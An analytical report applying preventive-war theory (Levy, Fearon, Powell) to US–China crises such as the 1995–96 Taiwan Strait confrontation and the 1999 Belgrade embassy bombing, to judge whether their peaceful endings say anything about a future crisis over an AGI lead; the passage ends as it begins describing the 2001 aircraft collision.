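# Preventive-war motives in US–China crises: the historical record and a crisis over an AGI lead

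## What a preventive motive is and how to recognise one

No confrontation between the United States and China since 1995 has led to war, which reassures some analysts about a future crisis over artificial intelligence. This report tests the claim that the record is less reassuring than it seems, because those confrontations were about face, sovereignty claims and the return of an aircrew. On this view, a crisis over an imminent lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, would be about one side's fear of lasting subordination.

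Political scientists say leaders have a preventive motive when they wish to fight or coerce now because they expect to be militarily weaker later and fear what follows. They may fear that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else and keep that position. A state that expects never to recover from such a lead faces lasting subordination. The political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Others have found the motive in Japan's attacks on Russia in 1904 and on the United States in 1941. The motive does not always lead to war. Britain, for example, let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century without a fight. Whether any American or Chinese leader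 had such a motive in a past crisis is a question of fact, and answering it requires a fairly narrow definition.

### Levy's definition

In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), the political scientist Jack Levy traced the preventive motive to leaders' perception that their state's military power and potential are declining relative to those of a rising adversary, and to their fear of the consequences. He built on this in a 2008 article and spelled out those consequences in a short essay, *Preventive War* (2011). Leaders expect to bargain from a weaker position, to face growing demands from an increasingly powerful adversary, and perhaps to fight anyway on worse terms.

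The decline is relative, so a state whose forces grow every year can still have the motive if its rival's forces grow faster. Because the motive depends on what decision makers perceive, two rivals can have it at once. Levy suggests the Franco-Prussian War as a possible case, with France afraid of a rising Prussia and Prussia concerned about French army reforms. For the same reason, he leaves the target's real intentions out of the definition, so a government may act on a preventive motive against a neighbour that never meant to attack it.

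In this account, the main issue is power, and the particular quarrel between the two states is secondary. Silverstone, another scholar of preventive war, makes the same distinction between a conflict over concrete issues and a war that leaders start in order to halt a decline in their relative power. The objection to taking comfort from past US–China crises depends on this distinction.

Levy prefers to speak of a preventive motive or strategy rather than of preventive wars as a class, because most wars have several causes and he can think of no case in which the preventive motive was sufficient by itself. When he does call a war preventive, he means that the preventive motive was its primary cause. The distinction is useful for the US–China record because leaders can have a preventive motive in a crisis that ends peacefully, as every US–China confrontation since 1995 has. The absence of preventive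 wars among these confrontations therefore doesn't show whether leaders had the motive.

A power shift, a change over time in each side's chances of winning a war, need not put the rising state ahead. A limited gain can be enough if it carries the adversary over a military threshold. Levy's clearest example is the nuclear threshold, and he cites Israel's strikes on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and on a Syrian facility in 2007. He also lists Russia's completion of the trans-Siberian railway, which increased its reach in East Asia, and the Czech sale of arms to Egypt in 1955. Such gains come all at once, often from a purchase or a technical breakthrough, and the usual statistical indices of national power do not capture them well.

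### Other reasons to act soon

Leaders can be in a hurry to fight for reasons that have little to do with a coming loss of power. Writers most often confuse prevention with pre-emption, which means striking first in the belief that an enemy attack is imminent. Leaders who pre-empt would rather have no war at all, but want the advantage of striking first if one is about to start. A preventive motive is the desire for a war soon to avoid the risk of a worse one later, even though the attack leaders fear may be years away or may never come. Levy classes Israel's 1967 strike on Egyptian airfields as pre-emptive and its strike on the Iraqi reactor as preventive.

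Who fires first does not reliably show whether a war is preventive or pre-emptive. According to Levy, German leaders in 1914 wanted a war to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first, to shift the blame. Writers on AI sometimes use the two words interchangeably. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, warns of a "pre-emptive war" before one state develops superintelligence, but its argument is mainly the one Fearon uses to explain preventive war.

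Fear of losing prestige is also different from a preventive motive. Jonathan Renshon, in a 2006 book on why leaders choose war, defines prevention as action to forestall a grave threat to national security, and he counts the loss of status or prestige as such a threat. The historian Paul Schroeder extends the term to wars that states launch to rescue a collapsing international order. Levy rejects both definitions because they group too many things together and make causes harder to identify. His objection is especially relevant to China and the United States. Face, a government's standing with its own public and other states, has been at stake in nearly every dispute between them, so on Renshon's definition a quarrel over an apology might count as a preventive crisis. That would erase the contrast between past crises and a crisis over AGI by definition, before anyone had looked at the evidence.

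The motive hardest to distinguish from a preventive one is the closing window, the belief that an aim attainable now will soon be out of reach, whether or not the balance of military power is changing. A government might think that a disputed island will declare independence next year, or that a friendly administration abroad is about to lose office. "Better now than later" describes its thinking, but it does not expect to be the weaker side in a later war. Some scholars read China's conduct over Taiwan in this way. Renshon's definition is broad, but even he seems to separate the two motives, since the bookseller Schweitzer Online describes his book as weighing declining power and the belief in a short window for action as separate causal factors.

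### The commitment problem

War kills people and destroys wealth that the two sides could have divided, so there must be some peaceful deal that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon gives two reasons why rational leaders sometimes fail to agree on one. First, each side has private knowledge of its own strength and resolve and a reason to misrepresent it to get a better deal, so they may misjudge each other. Second, even if they judge each other correctly, they may be unable to trust a deal because one of them will have a reason to break it later. This is the commitment problem, and Fearon treats preventive war as one form of it.

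A rising state would often gladly promise future moderation in exchange for safety while it is still weak. But no court or police force can hold it to its word, and once it is strong, keeping the promise would mean giving up things it could take. Fearon suggests that before 1914 Russian leaders might have wished to commit to restraint in the Balkans to avert an attack by Austria and Germany. Such a deal was not worth proposing, because everyone could see that a stronger Russia would press its interests there whatever its wider aims.

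This argument does not depend on ill will or misunderstanding. Fearon concludes from it, contrary to the usual way of talking about prevention, that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept, and that it may do so without expecting anyone to attack it. Game Theory 101's *Preventive War*, a short teaching page, describes the choice as one between a costly but advantageous war today and an efficient but disadvantageous peace tomorrow.

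*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a general answer to how large the shift must be. This is a simplified version of its reasoning. Two states divide a stake worth 1 in every period. The declining state would win a war now with probability p1, and a war in any later period with the lower probability p2. The winner takes the whole stake permanently. The declining state loses cD by fighting and the rising state loses cR, both measured as shares of the stake. The declining state gives the present a weight of 1 − d, and the next period and everything after it a weight of d, where d is between 0 and 1.

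Fighting now is worth p1 − cD to the declining state. To find out what peace is worth, begin with the later period. By then the rising state could win a war with probability 1 − p2 at a cost of cR, so it will never accept less than 1 − p2 − cR. The most that it can credibly leave to the declining state is the remainder, p2 + cR. In the present period it is still weak and can, at the limit, hand over everything, a share of 1. Weighting the two periods gives the value of the best peace that the rising state could be trusted to keep, and the declining state fights if war is worth more:

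p1 − cD > (1 − d) + d(p2 + cR)

If p1 = 0.6, both costs are 0.1 and the weight on the future, d, is 0.9, fighting now is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. If the declining state expects its chance of victory to drop to 0.2, the best peace is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37, so it fights. If it expects a drop only to 0.5, the best peace is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64, so it does not fight. With these values, war and peace are worth the same when the later chance of victory is about 0.34.

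| Later chance of victory (p2) | Cost of war to each side | Weight on the future (d) | Value of war now | Value of best peace | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.37 | war |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.64 | peace |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.46 | peace |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.58 | peace |

The third and fourth rows keep the steep fall to 0.2. Either doubling the costs of war or shortening the horizon is enough to preserve peace. For a very patient state, with d close to 1, the condition simplifies to p1 − p2 > cD + cR, so the fall in the chance of victory has to exceed the combined costs of war. Powell reaches the same kind of rule, measuring costs as the fraction of the stake that fighting destroys. He finds more generally that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides save by not fighting. A slow decline of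 the same total size may never meet that condition.

In all these figures, the declining state gets the best terms its rival would accept. Fearon assumes instead that the rising state makes the demands and, once it is strong, leaves the declining state no better off than it would be in a war. If the later chance of victory is 0.5, the declining state then keeps 0.4 of the stake instead of 0.6. Peace is now worth 0.46, less than the 0.5 from fighting now, so a modest decline that looked harmless ends in war. Whether decline leads to war therefore depends a good deal on how leaders expect the other side to behave once it is stronger.

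Levy's conditions for a strong motive fit this arithmetic well. The motive grows with the size and permanence of the expected shift and the chance of winning now at little loss. It also grows if leaders expect the adversary to exploit its strength, for example because of a long rivalry or an unresolved territorial dispute. A rapid shift strengthens the motive because it leaves less time to rearm, find allies or come to terms. Levy expects the motive to be stronger in a world of two leading powers than in a world of several, since a declining state has fewer potential allies. Electoral politics may weaken the motive, because elected leaders bear the political consequences of a war fought now but can leave the consequences of delay to their successors, which means a lower d in the formula.

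No government has reliable figures for p1 or p2, and the formula treats each state as a single decision-maker, so it can only help check an argument about a real crisis. The motive also usually acts alongside other causes. Fearon doubts that preventive logic alone caused the war of 1914. German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the July crisis that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia, and their fear of Russian growth made them much more willing to risk that it would not. In other crises too, the motive will probably appear more often as a tolerance for danger than as a settled plan to attack.

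### Four tests

Levy warns that behaviour alone cannot establish the motive. A government that wants conquest may call its war preventive, and a government with a preventive motive may manoeuvre the other side into firing first. Four questions help to identify the motive. They apply to each government separately, because one may have had the motive when the other did not.

1. What did leaders say in private about future power? The best evidence is an internal record in which decision makers compare the balance of forces now with the balance later and draw a conclusion about timing. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, said in 1912 that he thought war unavoidable and "the sooner the better". President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state in 1953 that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might oblige the United States to consider starting a war at the best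 moment it could choose. Powell uses the letter to illustrate a slightly different mechanism, the burden of permanent armament, but it is the kind of document to look for. It is also a warning, because Eisenhower never started that war. Public speeches count for much less, since leaders write them to justify themselves.

2. What did they demand? A government with a preventive motive basically wants war, as Levy puts it, in the sense that it would ask for enormous concessions and make few or none of its own to avoid one. One would also expect its demands to aim at the sources of the rival's strength, such as a reactor, a railway or an armament programme. An apology leaves the rival exactly as strong as it was.

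3. Could a concession within the other side's gift end the matter? A government can release prisoners or express regret in a day, and it cannot easily take either back. A promise to use future power gently is worth little, for the reasons that Fearon and Powell give. There is an exception. A rising state may be able to limit its new strength or hand some of it over, and Fearon reads the old European custom of "compensation" in this light: a state that gained territory was expected to let others gain as well. A preventive crisis can therefore end in a concession, but the concession has to reach the power itself. Territory complicates the test, because some land is a source of military power. Whoever gains the Golan Heights is stronger in the next dispute, and a quarrel over such ground may be partly a quarrel over future power.

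4. Did leaders think that delay would help or hurt them? German commanders in 1914 were confident that they could beat Russia alone for years to come, but feared that by 1917 they might lose a war against Russia and France together. British leaders in the mid-1930s expected Germany's advantage to be temporary, and Levy regards that expectation as the critical factor behind appeasement. Leaders who believe that time is on their side lack a preventive motive and have every reason to play for time. The reverse does not follow. A belief that delay hurts is also what one would find with pre-emption or a closing window, and it counts as preventive only if leaders tied it to a coming loss of military power.

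### Crises, near crises and closed archives

Some of the confrontations since 1995 came closer to war than others. In *Understanding the Historical Record*, the introduction to a volume on Sino-American crises, Michael Swaine reserves the term political-military crisis for an event that touches core interests, puts leaders under time pressure and threatens great losses or offers great gains. The parties must also know or believe that serious military conflict may follow. In a near crisis, interests also conflict and leaders are also under time pressure, but there is no realistic probability of fighting.

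Swaine counts the Taiwan Strait confrontation of 1995–96 as a crisis, though many American officials apparently did not. He counts two later events as near crises, the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the collision between an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter in 2001. If he is right, two of these three cases were never realistically close to war, and their peaceful endings are weak evidence of what either government would do when war is close.

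His account also includes a term that is easy to misread. He reports that Chinese observers have generally seen Beijing's conduct in most territorial crises since 1949 as a justified form of "preventive deterrence", meaning action to stop the erosion of the territorial status quo. This is prevention in the everyday sense, so the phrase is not evidence that Beijing feared military decline, though such a fear may have been present in some of these crises.

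Evidence about motives is uneven. American records of the 1950s and 1960s are largely open, so historians can read what presidents and their advisers said about the future balance of power. The Chinese leadership's internal records for the crises since 1995 are closed, so outsiders rely on public statements, memoirs, interviews and the work of scholars with varying access. Swaine's description of Chinese motives, for example, draws on published research and on remarks by participants at a 2004 conference in Beijing. These sources are useful, but any government has an interest in looking restrained, and Fearon notes that states may hide a real willingness to fight to avoid appearing the aggressor.

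Even when archives are open, historians can disagree about motives. Germany's decision for war in 1914 is one of the most closely studied in history, yet the historian Fritz Fischer concluded that it was unprovoked aggression, while Levy and many others see a strong preventive motive in it. For China, the more basic problem is missing evidence. If the available sources contain no argument for fighting before the balance turned, it may be that nobody in Beijing made one, or that somebody did and the minutes are still secret. This also skews comparison, because preventive remarks will turn up more often in Washington than in Beijing even if the two leaderships thought alike. Judgments about Chinese motives therefore have to rely mainly on what Beijing demanded, what it settled for and how it handled time, and a finding that its leaders had no preventive motive has to stay provisional.

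## The Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96

Taiwan has had its own government since 1949, when the Nationalists (the Kuomintang) lost the mainland to the Communists but kept the island. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and refuses to rule out taking it by force. The United States has recognised Beijing since 1979 and keeps only unofficial relations with Taipei. Under its "one-China" policy, it acknowledges Beijing's claim without endorsing it. This arrangement came under strain in 1995, and within ten months China had fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan's ports and the United States had sent two aircraft carrier groups. Officials and advisers on both sides later talked to scholars, so there is much evidence about what each government asked for and what it accepted.

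### From a visa to a show of force

In April 1995 the US secretary of state, Warren Christopher, told China's foreign minister, Qian Qichen, that a visa for Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, would be inconsistent with Washington's unofficial relations with Taiwan. A month later President Clinton let Lee visit for a reunion at Cornell University. Ross (2000), in *The 1995–96 Taiwan Strait Confrontation*, attributes the reversal to pressure from Congress. The House had backed the visit by 360 votes to 0 and the Senate by 97 to 1. At Cornell Lee spoke repeatedly of "the Republic of China on Taiwan", which further angered Beijing.

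China called off official visits and recalled its ambassador. Then, between 21 and 24 July, it fired six short-range ballistic missiles into the sea 80 miles northeast of Taiwan. According to a declassified American intelligence report cited in *Averting Escalation and Avoiding War* (Gunness and Saunders 2022), the military had offered the leadership several options, some of them more aggressive. China held live-fire exercises with at least 59 naval ships in August.

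Meanwhile, diplomats were negotiating. On 1 August Christopher gave Qian a confidential letter in which Clinton opposed independence for Taiwan and declined to support its membership of the United Nations. Beijing was not satisfied and asked for a new joint communiqué, in addition to the three that already governed relations between the two countries. It would commit the United States against Taiwanese independence and deal with future visits by Taiwan's leaders. Washington refused. When Clinton met President Jiang Zemin in New York on 24 October, he repeated in confidence the letter's positions on independence and the United Nations, and told Jiang that visits by Taiwan's leaders would be "unofficial, private, and rare".

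Beijing then tried to influence Taiwan's voters. In November 1995, shortly before Taiwan's legislative elections, it held an exercise with 17,000 troops and 300 naval vessels that included a mock landing on a Chinese island. The Kuomintang, Lee's party, barely kept its majority, and Chinese leaders seem to have concluded that the exercises worked. In January Jiang ordered larger ones to coincide with Taiwan's first democratic presidential election. On 8 March 1996 China fired three missiles into zones less than 50 miles from the ports of Keelung and Kaohsiung, and a fourth followed on 13 March.

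The United States had criticized the earlier exercises mildly. This time it sent two carrier groups. *Managing Crisis and Sustaining Peace between China and the United States*, by the Chinese scholar Wu (2008), describes this as the largest US naval deployment in the Pacific since the Vietnam War. The secretary of defense, William Perry, first proposed sending the carriers through the strait, but his senior military advisers thought this needlessly provocative, and the ships stayed outside. Both governments also signaled limits on their actions. Washington told Beijing that the carriers would not enter the strait. Beijing announced the dates and places of its exercises in advance and privately assured the Americans that it would not attack the small islands that Taiwan holds off the Chinese coast. Under American pressure, Taiwan postponed a live-fire exercise on one of those islands. The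 crisis ended with Lee's election victory on 23 March.

### Status and credibility

Ross argues that the two governments had different goals, so both could succeed. China wanted the United States to stop what it saw as growing support for Taiwanese independence, and wanted Lee to stop trying to redefine the island's status. The United States used its ships to protect its reputation for standing by its partners, not to defend any particular policy on Taiwan. Washington became more careful about Taiwan's status, and Asian governments concluded that it would still defend the island. Ross considers the confrontation unnecessary because both sides were content to return to the position before Lee's visit. That would be surprising if either had been trying to stop the other from growing stronger.

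His evidence is better for Washington than for Beijing. He interviewed several of the American officials who handled the crisis, including the undersecretary of state who negotiated with the Chinese. In Beijing he spoke to policy analysts who advise the government, and they may have made the leaders' thinking sound tidier than it was. Other accounts support his, however. Gunness and Saunders, who drew on interviews with American and Taiwanese participants, give much the same list of Chinese goals and add the wish to weaken Lee at home. In a separate paper, *Sino-American Crisis Management and the U.S.-Japan Alliance*, Swaine says that Chinese leaders link territorial integrity to the regime's legitimacy and their own survival in office. He thinks that the nearest American equivalent, short of a direct threat to the country, is the credibility of Washington's promises.

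Scholars disagree about who in Beijing pushed for force. Gunness and Saunders report that Jiang at first preferred a diplomatic response but that hardliners drove policy towards a harsher one. Andrew Scobell, who studies the Chinese military, sees a consensus between civilian and military leaders. On either account, Chinese leaders were considering how to respond to a political affront and a political trend.

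### Applying the four tests

Little has come out about what Chinese leaders said in private, and most of it concerns their weakness at the time. According to Chinese military sources cited by Gunness and Saunders, commanders told Jiang frankly what their forces could and could not do. The leaders knew that a war across the strait would be very damaging and would probably fail, not least because the United States was likely to intervene. The one sign of concern about the military trend is Beijing's belief that an American sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan in 1992 had shifted the balance in the strait. Yet Beijing fired no missiles in response to that sale, and the six it did fire followed a visa that added nothing to Taiwan's forces.

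Gunness and Saunders list four influences on American policy: disagreements within the bureaucracy, the need for credibility in the region, an intelligence consensus that China was making a show of force, and the limits of China's military. They do not list fear of a stronger China in the future. The last influence suggests instead that American officials could be relaxed because China was weak.

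The demands are consistent with this account. China asked for a communiqué, an end to visits by Taiwan's leaders and a clear statement against independence. None of these would have required Taiwan or the United States to give up a ship or an aircraft. The United States wanted to move on to trade, human rights and arms proliferation. It obtained one concession related to military power, the suspension of Chinese nuclear assistance to Iran, but this did not limit China's own strength.

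Washington could restate its policy as a concession at any time, and did so several times, but Beijing had little reason to believe it. Christopher's assurance in April had lasted only a month, and Qian complained that words had to be followed by deeds. This looks like a commitment problem, but not the kind that Fearon connects with preventive war. Clinton went back on the assurance because Congress wanted Lee to come, not because the United States had grown stronger.

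The evidence on the fourth test, whether leaders thought delay would hurt them, is mixed. China had strong military reasons to wait. Ross reports that after Washington refused a fourth communiqué, Beijing shelved the issue until it had more leverage, which a government would be unlikely to do if it expected to be weaker later. But delay seemed to help Lee politically. Taiwan was becoming a democracy, and support there for independence had risen from 8 per cent in 1989 to 27 per cent in 1994. If Chinese leaders felt they had to act soon, these political trends were probably the reason.

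### Force against an unfavourable trend

The best evidence for a preventive motive is that time seemed to be working against Beijing politically. The political scientist Thomas Christensen's 2001 essay *Tracking China's Security Relations* argues that the People's Republic has most often used force to slow, halt or reverse trends that its leaders thought harmful to China's long-term security. His cases include the strait crises of 1954–55 and 1995–96 and the fighting against India in 1962, the Soviet Union in 1969 and Vietnam in 1979. In his account, Beijing can do this without military superiority because it uses force to coerce its enemies, not to conquer them. Christensen returned to the subject in a later chapter, *Windows and War*.

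Fravel (2008), in *Power Shifts and Escalation*, tests a related idea on all 23 of China's territorial disputes since 1949. He draws on Levy's theory of preventive war, but replaces a state's overall power with its bargaining power in a particular dispute. That bargaining power depends on how much of the disputed land the state holds and how well it can project military force over the whole area. When an adversary improves its position in either respect, the declining side becomes more pessimistic about diplomacy and more willing to fight. It may use force to seize land or to show that it will not give up its claim.

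China used force in only six of the 23 disputes and offered concessions in 17. Fravel finds that on its land borders, China used force only against the few neighbours strong enough to challenge its hold on disputed ground. Elsewhere it used force where it held little or none of what it claimed, as with Taiwan and the islands of the South China Sea. In both settings, China was usually responding to a move by the other side. India, for example, had set up dozens of new posts on disputed land in the Himalayas before China attacked in 1962. A Chinese diplomat recalled that Mao Zedong expected an attack to bring ten years of stability to the border.

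Fravel concedes that his theory fails to explain China's assaults on Vietnamese hilltops in the early 1980s, and he calls 1995–96 a borderline case because China never engaged Taiwan's forces in combat, although the March missile tests effectively blockaded two ports. He also counts many kinds of events as signs of decline, from troop deployments to road building and elections, so a historian who looks for one before any given clash has a good chance of finding it. The quiet periods therefore matter to his argument because they show whether China held back when its position was stable, as it largely did in the Taiwan dispute.

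### The crises of 1954–55 and 1958

Fravel's best evidence on Taiwan comes from the 1950s, for which Chinese memoirs and document collections let him quote Mao. On 3 September 1954 Chinese artillery began to shell Jinmen, an island the Nationalists held just off the mainland. By then the United States had been sending Taiwan more fighter aircraft for over a year, which made it harder for China to control the air over the strait. It had also signed security treaties with several of China's neighbours and was discussing one with Taiwan. Chinese leaders feared that such a treaty would make Taiwan's separation as permanent as the partitions of Germany and Korea seemed to be.

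Mao told the Politburo in July that China must find ways "to destroy the possibility" of the treaty, and that it would be a serious political mistake not to take up the task of liberating Taiwan now. The shelling did not prevent the treaty, which Washington and Taipei signed in December. China then seized the Dachen islands, further north, early in 1955.

The second crisis began on 23 August 1958, when China shelled Jinmen again, along with the island of Mazu. The military trend had worsened for China in the meantime. It learned in March 1957 that the United States planned to base nuclear-tipped Matador missiles on Taiwan, and American and Taiwanese forces exercised together that November. An offer of peaceful unification had also failed, and in December Beijing broke off talks with the United States because Washington had replaced its ambassador with a lower-ranking official. By January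 1958, China was planning an attack on the islands. Mao chose August largely because he wanted a crisis to mobilise the population for the Great Leap Forward, his drive for rapid economic growth. Two days into the shelling, he said that its main purpose was to test American resolve.

Washington's response was far more threatening in the strait crises of the 1950s than in 1996. Swaine notes that it threatened to use tactical nuclear weapons to keep China from seizing the offshore islands, though he thinks it very unlikely that President Eisenhower was prepared to use them.

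Both episodes come closer to a preventive motive than 1995–96 does. Aircraft deliveries and nuclear missiles change who would win a war, and Levy treats a large arms sale as a possible power shift. Even so, Mao's conduct in 1958 suggests that he cared more about the claim to Taiwan than about the military balance. He ended the crisis when he concluded that the United States might press the Nationalists to abandon the offshore islands. The islands physically linked Taiwan to the mainland, and he preferred to leave Nationalist garrisons just off his coast rather than see that link cut.

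After 1958, American support for Taiwan levelled off, and so did the danger of war. In 1962 the Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek prepared to invade a mainland weakened by famine, and China moved five divisions to the coast. The American ambassador in Warsaw then assured his Chinese counterpart that Washington would not support a Nationalist attack, and no fighting followed.

### Losing a claim and losing power

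Fravel is right that Chinese leaders used force because they feared the future, which corrects the view that the crisis was only about an insult. Levy's definition of a preventive motive is narrower, because it requires leaders to fear future military weakness. Fravel acknowledges this difference, saying that he has moved from general uncertainty about a state's position in the world to concrete concerns about a particular dispute.

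A hypothetical example shows how China could fear losing Taiwan permanently without fearing a decline in its relative power. Suppose China has the same small chance of winning a war over Taiwan this year and ten years from now, so its relative power does not change. If it does nothing, there is a 40 per cent chance that Taiwan's separation becomes permanent. If missile tests would reduce that chance to 20 per cent, the reduction is worth a fifth of the value Beijing places on the island, and leaders will order the tests if they judge the expected harm to China, including the risk of war, to be smaller than that. The tests may still be worthwhile if leaders expect China's chances in a war to improve, although that expectation would remove any preventive motive.

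The two fears also require different kinds of reassurance. In July 1999 Lee described relations across the strait as "special state-to-state" relations, and in August 2002 his successor, Chen Shui-bian, spoke of one country on each side. Beijing reacted angrily both times. The United States quickly reaffirmed its one-China policy, in 1999 through channels that included a telephone call from Clinton to Jiang, and China did not use force. Fravel credits the American statements. China's military weakness may have helped too, but it is at least plausible that the statements were enough, because Beijing feared American backing for independence, which Washington could withhold. A state that feared its rival's growing strength would get little comfort from a statement of policy, and presumably even less if the rival were close to AGI.

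The two kinds of loss can be hard to separate. An independent Taiwan allied with the United States would weaken China's military position. In his 2001 essay, Christensen reported that many people in China feared that its security might be worse in 2020 than in 2010 because of American technology and alliances. They worried especially about missile defences, since ballistic missiles were China's best means of coercing Taiwan. If Chinese leaders had acted on this fear of military decline, their motive would have been preventive in Levy's sense. But most of the projects Christensen describes, including a missile defence system that the United States and Japan agreed in 1998 to develop, took shape after the crisis. They illustrate how a closing window can turn into a preventive motive, but they don't show that this had happened by 1995.

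On the available evidence, China saw a closing window in 1995–96 but had no preventive motive, or at most a weak one related to arms sales to Taiwan. The United States saw no closing window and had no preventive motive, and this finding is firmer than the one for China.

### Arming and waiting

China's later actions support this reading. It had begun to strengthen its forces before the crisis, but inflation offset much of the growth in its defence budget in the early 1990s. By Christensen's figures, official spending rose by 12 per cent in real terms in 2000 and was due to rise by 18 per cent in 2001, a pace that would double it about every four years. Chinese strategists wrote about how to defeat a stronger opponent without first catching up with it, using accurate conventional missiles, attacks on information systems, and blockades with submarines and mines. James Holmes, who writes on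 naval strategy, describes the result as a "contested zone" in which American ships would be at risk. According to Gunness and Saunders, by 2022, when House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taipei, China had acquired forces to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan and had many more military options than in 1996.

A long build-up makes sense for a government that expects its military position to improve with time. In 1996 Beijing was too weak to keep the American carriers away, so it prepared for the next crisis instead of fighting while its forces were inferior. It kept some pressure on Taipei by threatening, in a February 2000 white paper, to use force if Taiwan refused indefinitely to hold talks on unification, but it set no deadline.

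The build-up also makes the peaceful end of the crisis a weaker precedent. *China's Forbearance Has Limits*, a study of how Beijing signals its threats, attributes the lack of direct conflict with the United States since the Korean War partly to China's awareness that it was the weaker side, and cautions that the record may not carry over to a future crisis over Taiwan. If Beijing held back in 1996 because it was weaker, its build-up since then has given it less reason to do so again.

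## The embassy bombing of 1999 and the aircraft collision of 2001

China was still in the early years of this build-up when the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999 and an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island in April 2001. Swaine classifies both as near crises. Chinese citizens died in both incidents, and the Chinese public was very angry, but the two governments settled them with expressions of regret, modest payments and the release of the American aircrew.

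### The bombing in Belgrade

NATO began bombing Yugoslavia in March 1999 over its treatment of Albanians in the province of Kosovo. China opposed the campaign, which bypassed the United Nations Security Council, where China has a veto. Relations with Washington were already poor. In April President Clinton had turned down the terms that China's premier, Zhu Rongji, offered for joining the World Trade Organization, and Republicans in Congress were accusing China of nuclear espionage.

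Around midnight on 7 May, an American B-2 bomber dropped five 2,000-pound satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy. They killed three journalists, Shao Yunhuan, Xu Xinghu and Zhu Ying, and injured more than 20 staff members. About ten hours later, the Security Council met at China's request. According to the United Nations' *China, at Security Council Meeting, Registers Strongest Possible Protest* (1999), the Chinese representative accused NATO of flagrantly attacking the embassy from several angles.

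China's leaders had met that morning, Beijing time, and believed the bombing was intentional. Wu traces this belief to a suspicion that "rogue elements" in the American military and intelligence services had plotted it. The leaders let students demonstrate but had them driven to the American missions, partly to keep laid-off workers from joining a march through the streets. President Jiang Zemin and Zhu had both argued for closer ties with Washington, so they were badly placed to argue for restraint. Crowds damaged the American embassy in Beijing and burned the consul general's residence in Chengdu. On 9 May Vice President Hu Jintao appealed for calm on television, and by 12 May the protests were over.

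The government's own measures were milder. On 10 May it postponed high-level military contacts and consultations on arms control, proliferation and international security, and suspended a dialogue on human rights. The same day the foreign minister, Tang Jiaxuan, presented four demands to the American ambassador. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *U.S.-led NATO's Attack on the Chinese Embassy* (2000) lists them as an open and official apology, a thorough investigation, prompt publication of the results, and severe punishment of those responsible.

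By then several American officials had expressed regret. The ambassador apologised on the first morning. The defence secretary and the director of the CIA issued a joint statement of deep regret, and Clinton called the bombing a tragic mistake in an informal exchange with reporters, where he also defended the air war. Beijing found these statements inadequate. On 10 May Clinton publicly told the Chinese people and their leaders, "I apologize, I regret this," and Chinese media began to report the American apologies the next day. On 14 May Jiang accepted a telephone call from Clinton, having declined one a few days before. Wu thinks the reaction might have been very different if Clinton had promptly apologised and promised to investigate and pay compensation.

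### The American explanation

In mid-June Clinton sent Thomas Pickering, the under secretary of state for political affairs, to Beijing to explain the bombing. Pickering told his hosts that the intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency (*Pickering on Embassy Bombing*, 1999). The Americans had its street address but no map that showed the building. An intelligence officer estimated the location from the numbering of parallel streets, a method soldiers use to find their way on the ground but far too imprecise for bombing. The building he picked out was the Chinese embassy, about 300 metres from the real target.

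Two further safeguards failed. The databases of buildings to avoid still listed the embassy in the old part of the city, which it had left some years before. Reviewers in Europe and at the Pentagon considered the target's military value and the risk to its surroundings, but nobody questioned its location. One officer suspected that the building was not the procurement agency, but he did not suspect that it was an embassy. Missed telephone calls and a lack of follow-up kept his doubts from reaching senior commanders in time. In July George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, told a House committee that he bore ultimate responsibility for the role of intelligence in the bombing, as the CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999) records.

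Chinese officials rejected the explanation point by point, saying that the United States must have known where the embassy was, that its method of finding the target made no sense, and that so many checks could not all have failed. Pickering had given them some grounds for doubt by conceding that the embassy's address was in the telephone book and that many American diplomats must have visited the building. In October the British newspaper *The Observer* and the Danish newspaper *Politiken* published a joint investigation that concluded the bombing was deliberate. The encyclopedia article *United States bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade* mentions this claim and adds that the CIA dismissed one officer.

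The two governments settled without agreeing on the facts. On 30 July the United States agreed to pay $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and on 16 December it agreed to pay $28 million for the embassy. China agreed to pay $2.87 million for the damage protesters had done to American missions, according to doc.surf's *United States bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade*, another copy of the encyclopedia article. When the Chinese foreign ministry announced the December agreement, it repeated its demand for a full investigation and severe punishment. China had received an apology, a report and compensation, and it did not make the remaining demands a condition for ending the dispute.

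### The collision near Hainan

The American aircraft in the 2001 collision was an EP-3, a slow four-engined propeller plane that collects electronic intelligence. In the second half of 2000 the United States increased its surveillance flights to four or five a week, about 50 miles off the Chinese coast. Chinese officers had already complained that the flights came too close, and American officers had replied that the aircraft were in international airspace. From December Chinese pilots intercepted the flights more aggressively, and Washington protested twice. An American video from January showed a Chinese fighter within 20 feet of a surveillance plane.

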